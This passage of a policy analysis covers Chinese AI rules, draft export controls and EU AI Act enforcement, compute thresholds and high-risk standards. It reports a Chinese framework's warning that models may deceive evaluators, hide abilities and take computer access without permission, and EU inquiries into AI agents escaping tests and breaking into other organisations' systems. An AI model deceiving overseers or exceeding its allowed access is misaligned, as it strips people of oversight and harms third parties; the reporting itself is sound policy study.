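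These rules are precautionary in form because a company must satisfy the regulator before launch. But they mostly govern a model's output, and they exempt models not offered to the public. A developer that used a powerful model internally to build its successor would not have to register it. Amodei's 14-day wait addresses the danger of this kind of internal use.

Chinese regulators generally write rules for one application at a time. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) calls this a "small-incision" approach. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* describes measures from July 2026 on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI that are meant to stop AI from harming, deceiving or exploiting people. Officials are also organising ethics reviews in several cities. Much of this is ordinary consumer protection and has little to do with censorship or catastrophic risk.

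The policy on agents addresses frontier risk more directly. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* explains that earlier regulation focused on registration, content and data. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the NDRC and the industry ministry identified "operational loss of control" as a danger. Developers must improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China has also started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. The standard's value will depend on how developers must demonstrate control, and on whether the NDRC, which also promotes adoption, accepts rules that slow adoption.

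### The safety framework

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to risks and remedies. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the second version, from September 2025, introduced principles for grading risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read this version as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

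The third version replaced it on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, and raises many of the same concerns. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and acquire computer access without permission. It adds that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control.

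The committee lists these dangers alongside very different ones, such as illegal outputs. It also classes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips as a safety risk inherent in AI. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* points out that the framework covers threats to state ideology and "cognitive warfare" as well. This grouping is less strange in Chinese, because *anquan* means both safety from accidents and security against enemies. But a company could improve *anquan* considerably by filtering political content without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

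The framework is not mandatory, although regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to the law scholar Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260 also describes promoting innovation as the top priority. A developer that found signs of deception in a model would therefore have official advice on what to do, but the framework would not require it to stop.

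### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes two levels of control. The proposal would ban the export of certain tools that generate malicious code, models trained on the state's most sensitive "core data", and high-performance agents used in defence and core government systems. Companies would need a licence to export other items, including the most advanced general models.

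ChinaTalk explains that a model would need a licence if it met any of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, or weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk found that four released Chinese models met the size threshold in October, but none met the compute threshold. The size threshold will soon cover more models, because Alibaba plans some with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The top-ten test could cover almost any successful model, since the ministries have not said whose rankings count.

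The commerce ministry justified the controls partly on safety grounds. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, it warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. That is a good reason to restrict tools for writing malicious code but a poor one to restrict chip designs. The Indian Express opinion article *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the main purpose is leverage, because foreigners could still use the same models online through a Chinese provider that Beijing controls. This seems right, and an export licence also does nothing to protect people in China from a dangerous model.

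The export controls could still reduce catastrophic risk if officials used them to check open-weight models before release, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. For now, the ministry promises "automatic licensing" for open-source development, which lets exports go ahead once the company registers them. Technology that is already public is exempt, so developers have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

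### What Chinese companies promise and publish

Chinese developers have made voluntary commitments too. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, promised to set up safety teams, protect data and have testers attack their models to find weaknesses. In 2025, the research group Concordia AI found that three of 13 leading developers had published specific safety results and that none had published results on chemical or biological weapons or loss of control, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025).

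Individual companies describe similar measures. DeepSeek says it tests models for safety throughout development and recommends that humans approve agents' important actions, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Mint also reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons.

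The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 models, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The count is somewhat unfair because it gives minor releases the same weight as flagship models, and SemiAnalysis offered no comparable figure for American companies. More damagingly, SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

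Companies may have run such tests privately, and the government may have seen the results. But China's national safety institute is unlikely to fill the gap. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the institute mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models.

Serious accidents could also stay secret. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that companies must report major cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. The developer Z.ai used to publish a list of software flaws that its model had found, but it removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases. American federal law does not guarantee public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents.

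### Wasted investment and fast intervention

Targets have already led to waste. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes in the DigiChina forum how local governments raced to build data centres to meet their goals, often without checking whether there was enough electricity or demand. State-owned companies and government agencies added to the waste by running their own small data centres instead of renting cloud computing, so scattered sites compete for the same scarce chips. The new five-year plan gives central planners more control over where data centres go and is meant to direct work to idle ones. This may reduce duplication, but it relies on central planners to fix a problem that central targets helped create. Similar waste could follow in robotics, where a state-backed industry body sees a bubble, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

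The best argument for the Chinese system is its speed. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in the same forum that China's hierarchy can align laws, permits and local trials quickly once its leaders decide that an industry is strategic. Robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States, where companies began experimenting with them years earlier.

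The state can restrict AI just as quickly. Companies had to start registering exports on the day the ministries published their draft controls. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. A regulator that licenses chatbots can also halt one without a new law. The White House, by contrast, had to use an export law to ban Anthropic's models in June 2026.

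Speed helps only if officials learn of a danger while they can still do something about it. Zhang describes China's approach to generative AI as permissive, with regulators often waiting to intervene until problems are serious and visible. This is close to the opposite of precaution. Waiting can work for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the regulator can shut it down, but it works badly for an open-weight model that helps people make weapons, because copies will remain on computers around the world. China's support for open weights therefore weakens its strongest means of control.

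Schaefer suggests on the Trivium podcast that a major security incident might change Beijing's mind about open weights. She also thinks Beijing would close itself off rather than share what had happened, judging by its handling of COVID-19.

### Beijing's reply to the slowdown proposals

Amodei's September essay proposed an understanding with China. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger, and he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

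Beijing responded mainly to the threat. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, as saying on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. State newspapers were harsher. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily compared the American companies to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list.

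The next day Guo was more conciliatory. He called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Both statements fit Schaefer's interpretation that China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

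China has not announced a pause, and Business Standard finds no sign of one in its technology plans. This gives some support to Trump's fear that China would keep going while America waited. But Amodei's plan would have kept the chip restrictions in place during a slowdown, so Beijing's rejection of it is weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer that treated both countries equally.

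## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most advanced AI models to assess whether a new model could cause a catastrophe. The United States has no federal law requiring this, and China's binding rules mostly concern the output of public-facing chatbots. The EU requirement comes from the AI Act, adopted in June 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces it through its AI Office. Because the EU has postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, the rules for general-purpose models are for now the best evidence of how precautionary regulation of the most advanced AI works.

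### Which models count

The Act's main test for a general-purpose model is whether it "displays significant generality". That is vague, so the European Commission's *General FAQ* adds a rule of thumb. A model usually counts if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate either language or text-prompted images or video. Training a typical model with one billion parameters takes about that much computation, so the rule covers many small models. Exceptions include large models that do only one narrow task.

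The duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it has its headquarters. A business that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

Article 51 of the Act creates a second category, models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the threshold for the first category. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model exceeding this threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, for example because it is weaker than its training computation suggests, but the extra duties apply until the Commission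 agrees.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the strong form of the precautionary principle does, but only for how the model is classified. A developer that accepts the classification doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model.

### The duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under Article 53:

- Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request.
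- Tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models, whether open or closed:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
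- Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise while the company is still developing the model.
- Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the Commission's list of systemic risks includes cyberattacks, manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Companies must reduce these risks, but the Act sets no maximum level for any of them. No official has decided, for example, how small the risk of a pandemic must be.

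The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that the duties applied at once to models released after 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027. Few people may still be using those older models by then. The Commission could not enforce any of the duties until 2 August 2026.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The Code of Practice turns these general duties into specific measures. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security to Article 55. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show compliance. Any other company has to show "alternative adequate means", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate.

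Signing also has practical benefits. When the Commission confirmed the Code, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

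Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta must still obey the Act but has given up the easiest way to show that it does. It remains free to argue that the Act demands less than the Code. Its refusal also weakens the US administration's complaint that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign.

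### From a request to a fine

Enforcement normally has four steps:

1. **Information request.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.
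3. **Corrective order.** The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.
4. **Fine.** The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply before it decides. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A procedural law from July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), lets the Commission use the second power to demand a model's source code, its weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do. In September, Amodei asked for outside evaluators with nearly this much access. The EU could already demand such access for a particular evaluation, but not as a permanent arrangement.

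Before August 2026 the Commission had to rely on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model in May, but after four or five meetings Anthropic had not given it access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested.

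The Commission doesn't have to take the steps in order. It can fine a company for ignoring an information request. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. But the Commission needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so it would have more trouble stopping a company that had done all the required assessments and still built a dangerous model.

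Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion. A company with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, so the maximum fine is proportionally larger for small companies.

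A fine of €1.5 billion may be too small to deter the largest developers. It equals about 11 days of sales for the company in this example. Because the cap is based on the previous year's turnover, a company whose sales had since tripled would risk only 1% of its current turnover. In the pause game, a company weighs the expected penalty. If it thought it had a 20% chance of paying the maximum, that would be €300 million, or about two days of sales, and releasing a model a few weeks early could easily be worth more. Companies probably fear losing access to the EU market more than the fine.

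### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. An article on the legal site Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. His date may be right, since his firm represents providers.

One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and paperwork, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The second group was larger, which is unsurprising because few companies make models that could cause a catastrophe.

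In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about several incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, and it sent both companies further questions on 6 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

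Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires but that the Commission still lacked an overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies' lack of knowledge is the more worrying problem, because they cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

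OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision was delayed. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies, and it has not fined either company over the incidents.

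If it does open a case, the first argument will be about whether the Act applies. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and the incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about the Act's reach.

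The Commission has a good argument if the model was already on sale, because the exclusion covers only the period before release and Article 55 covers risks from development. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The developer has the stronger argument under the Act's wording if nobody outside the company had used the model. The Commission's guidance treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as use in a process essential to a product the company sells, but the guidance is not binding. If the courts reject it, the Act will do little to constrain companies that keep their strongest models to themselves and use them to build the next ones.

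### How a compute threshold ages

The 10²⁵ threshold has a different weakness. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. If the sixfold rate holds, a capability that first took 10²⁵ operations takes 10²⁵ ÷ 6ᵗ operations after *t* years. Because the estimate is uncertain, the table also shows a slower, threefold rate.

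| Years later | Operations needed at sixfold a year | Operations needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²² | 3.7 × 10²³ |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for the capability falls below the Commission's lower threshold of 10²³ after about two and a half years. A developer could then reproduce a model that was once subject to every duty in Article 55, using too little compute for it to count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's rule of thumb.

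On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which California uses and China has proposed for export licences, would therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world.

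The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers models that a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss, though Kaplan gave only an upper limit, so a Claude model could in principle fall below the EU's threshold too. The EU's threshold also covers the largest Chinese models if their developers offer them in Europe, since ChinaTalk estimates that they used about twice that much compute. This advantage may not last. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes just under 10²⁶ operations today will take less than 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

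Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably tell whether a model exceeds a computation threshold, and the AI Office depends on the developer to count honestly.

Whether the threshold's ageing matters depends on its purpose. The Act's criterion is whether a model is among the most advanced. A copy of a two-year-old frontier model is not, so by that criterion it should fall below the threshold. As training budgets grow, the Commission might even raise the threshold to avoid covering models far from the frontier. But if the old model could help someone make a biological weapon, so could the copy, even if better models exist by then. Someone worried about weapons would want to lower the threshold every year, which would soon bring hundreds of small developers under the rules.

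The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act from late July 2026. According to the Act's preamble, excerpted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, benchmarks and other indicators of capability should supplement the threshold. That seems better than changing the number, although Anthropic's experience with its own capability thresholds suggests that the tests will often be inconclusive.

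### Models below the line

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists factors such as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the computation used. The provider of a designated model has the same duties as the provider of a model above the threshold.

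Designation is the Act's best protection against the ageing problem, and it would suit a small model that turned out to be unusually good at hacking. But someone has to notice the model first, because its developer has no duty to notify the Commission or test for systemic risks until the model is classified. If the weights are public, thousands of people may have downloaded them by the time the panel raises an alert. Designation also uses the Act's relative standard, so a model with an old but dangerous capability might not qualify.

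### Does precaution paralyse?

Sunstein's objection that the strong precautionary principle paralyses decision-makers is easiest to see with medicines. A regulator that keeps a drug off the market until its makers have proved it safe protects some patients from side effects, but leaves others with the disease it would have treated. He thinks people miss this because they notice new risks more readily than familiar ones.

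Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology partners and security companies. A regulator that blocked a model like this altogether would keep a hacking tool from criminals, but also from defenders who could use it to find and repair flaws in hospital software. Blocking the model and allowing it could both lead to serious harm, so a rule against taking any serious risk gives the regulator no guidance.

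Gardiner responds by applying the precautionary principle only where some options could end in catastrophe and others could not. Delaying a drug or a model does real damage, but a society can recover from that, and it may not recover from an engineered pandemic. When only one option has an unacceptable worst case, the principle clearly rules that option out. Sunstein later accepted a narrower principle for catastrophic risks, so their views are closer than they first appear. But if delay could be catastrophic too, as people who think it would be a catastrophe for China to take the lead in AI believe, Gardiner's version gives no more guidance than the original.

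His reply also supports only part of the Act. It applies to pandemics and loss of control, but it doesn't justify the rules on copyright policies or training-data summaries, and it gives little support to the rules on most threats to fundamental rights. Those rules need the ordinary defence that they do more good than harm.

Sunstein's objection is weaker against the Act than against a ban, because the Act lets companies release models and mostly imposes delays and expenses on them. Suppose that testing delays a model by a month, which costs Europeans €1 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost €1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if the testing cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure a change in risk that small, but the example shows that a modest precaution can be justified even when disaster is unlikely.

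### Cost, staff and trade

Companies also complain about the cost and uncertainty of the rules. In April 2026 the industry association CCIA Europe used its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) to ask for "significant improvements" to the draft enforcement procedure.

The burden on a company depends on which compute threshold its model has crossed. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so 10²⁵ operations take about seven million chip-hours, or €14 million if an hour costs €2. A company that can afford this can also afford a safety team, and many companies above this threshold already test their models under their own frameworks. By the same calculation, 10²³ operations cost about €140,000. For a start-up that has spent that much, hiring a lawyer to write a copyright policy is a noticeable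 expense. The objection about cost is therefore strongest against duties like the copyright policy, which have the least to do with preventing catastrophe.

A more serious doubt is whether the AI Office can enforce the rules. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, but this depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

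That is sensible, and it makes the staffing look less hopeless. If ten companies had models above the threshold, the safety team would have nearly four people for each. It can also call on its scientific panel, which has 60 members according to The Brussels Times. But checking a company's claims takes more work than reading them. Three organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify information such as training computation and test results. The EU will need engineers as well as lawyers to do this.

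The last objection is that enforcement will provoke the United States. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension.

The threat is credible because the EU has much more at stake in trade than in fines. It sold the United States roughly €500 billion of goods in 2024, so an extra tariff of one percentage point would come to about €5 billion a year, though American importers would bear part of this. That is more than three times the largest possible fine on a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

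Several facts count against the charge that the EU is singling out American firms. Most frontier developers are American, so any rule for frontier models will affect them most, and the French company Mistral has signed the same Code. Virkkunen noted that several US states are also investigating the incidents. The civil-society groups that wrote to the Commission before its powers began argued that the regime would lose credibility if the Commission never used penalties.

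Trump could still raise tariffs, whether or not the charge is fair. But instead of fining a company or giving in, the Commission can accept commitments from it, make them legally binding, and reopen the case if the company breaks them. A binding commitment from OpenAI to isolate its test systems properly would probably do more for safety than a fine worth a few days of sales, and it would give Washington less to retaliate against.

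## The EU's delayed high-risk rules and the missing standards

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, with a Code of Practice to explain them. Its duties for "high-risk" AI systems were due a year later but had no equivalent guide. An amending law postponed them on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them would have applied. The EU had enacted these duties before there was an agreed way to meet them, and then delayed part of a precautionary law to wait for technical standards written largely by industry experts.

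### What a company that sells hiring software must do

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Most of the harms at issue are more familiar than those feared from frontier models, but the duties are precautionary because a company must meet them before it sells a system.

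Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the example of a sandwich chain that uses AI to screen job applicants' CVs. Inspectors can turn up unannounced to check the food, but no equivalent regime covers the software. Under the Act, the software's developer is the "provider" and has most of the duties. The chain is a "deployer", which must follow the provider's instructions, have staff oversee the system and, according to TechRound, tell workers before it starts using the system.

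The table shows some of the provider's duties. The last column is based on *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, Portail Qualité.

| Duty | For a CV-screening tool | European standard in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce the ways it could harm applicants | Draft |
| Data governance | Check the training data for gaps and bias | Drafts |
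| Record-keeping | Log what the tool does | Draft |
| Transparency | Explain its limits to employers | Draft |
| Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand and overrule it | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | Resist tampering | Draft |
| Quality management | Have procedures for all of the above | Published |

The provider must also write technical documentation, register the tool and assess whether it complies with the Act. For hiring tools, the provider does this assessment itself, without an outside body. The maximum fines are broadly the same as for general-purpose models.

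The duties are hard to meet without more detail. For example, the Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" but gives no figure. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A tool shortlists 60% of the qualified applicants of each sex and nobody else, so it picks 30 men and 24 women. Qualified men and women had the same chance of being shortlisted, but among all applicants, men were 25% more likely to be shortlisted than women. Whether the tool is biased depends on the measure, and a provider needs to know which one a regulator will use.

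### How a standard gets legal force

The EU has handled product safety this way since 1985. Legislators set "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. For the AI Act the process has five steps:

1. The Commission asks for standards. It sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, in May 2023 and revised it in 2025.
2. A committee called JTC 21, which the two bodies had set up in 2021, drafts them. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote.
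3. National standards bodies collect public comments on each draft and vote on it. They normally hold a second, formal vote on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

As with the Code of Practice, a provider that uses its own method instead of the standard must persuade the regulator that the method is good enough. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply, and it is largely up to the regulator to show that something is wrong. This presumption reverses the burden of proof that the strong precautionary principle puts on developers, so a lot depends on whether the standard is demanding.

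The system suits lifts, because engineers have long experience of how lifts fail and mostly agree on how to test them. They don't agree on how to test hiring software for bias, and choosing between the two measures above is partly a political decision. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it can refuse to cite a standard but cannot interfere in its technical content, so an unelected committee may choose the measure.

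### Late drafts

The original request set a deadline of April 2025. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together. By November the Commission was calling the standards "long-overdue", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

CEN and CENELEC had by then agreed to some shortcuts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. A small group would also finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because a flaw that someone pointed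 out during the enquiry could have ended up in a document with legal force.

The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, apparently did not need the shortcut. Its enquiry ended in January 2026, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the Commission cited the standard and that it became applicable on 14 October.

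CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything". The standard covers quality management, which is how a company organises and documents its work. It gives the maker of a CV-screening tool a good list of procedures, but it doesn't settle how much bias is acceptable.

The draft on risk management comes closer to answering that question. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, a page from the German standards body, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels. The Code of Practice does not specify them for frontier models either. Providers will have a standard way to set their own limits, which helps auditors but gives applicants little assurance.

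### Why Europe did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001

Adopting an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, might have saved years. Published in 2023, it sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and review its own performance. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does so.

The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, the Act's requirement for a quality management system, but ruled it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and in the purpose of their management systems. The standard is mainly meant to help an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly, while the Act is concerned with a product's effects on people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

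Suppose a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects many applicants over 50. Its maker could manage its own risk of a lawsuit or a lost customer very well and still neglect the applicants' risk of unemployment. The maker's risk may be small, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for organisations to assess how their AI affects people, but certification covers the organisation, not the tool, so it cannot show that the tool is safe to sell.

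Article 17 is the part of the Act most like ISO/IEC 42001, so the standard was even less likely to satisfy the duties on data or human oversight. JTC 21 had also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies, citing "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The Commission's objection seems sound, but it meant Europe had to write much of the material itself on a schedule that was already too short.

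### Fixed dates

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Once the Commission decided that enough support was in place, the rules would apply six months later for Annex III uses and a year later for products. Even if nothing was ready, they would apply by 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and by 2 August 2028 for products.

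The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) dropped the link and made the two outer limits the actual dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this one of the main compromises from the May negotiations. The regulation's preamble stresses legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays. A company can plan more easily for a fixed date than for one that depends on a committee it may not belong to.

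A floating date would also have created a bad incentive. Some of the experts who draft the standards work for companies that will have to obey the law, and each month of slow drafting would have given those companies another month before it applied. Even if nobody stalled deliberately, people who gain from a delay have less reason to settle their disagreements quickly.

With most of the standards still in draft, the rules would probably have started on the latest dates allowed anyway, so fixing those dates took away little protection. It also did nothing to finish the standards. EN 18286 took legal effect almost nine months after its enquiry closed. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German enquiry on the risk-management draft closed on 11 November 2026. At the same pace, that standard would take effect in August 2027, less than four months before providers of hiring tools have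 to comply.

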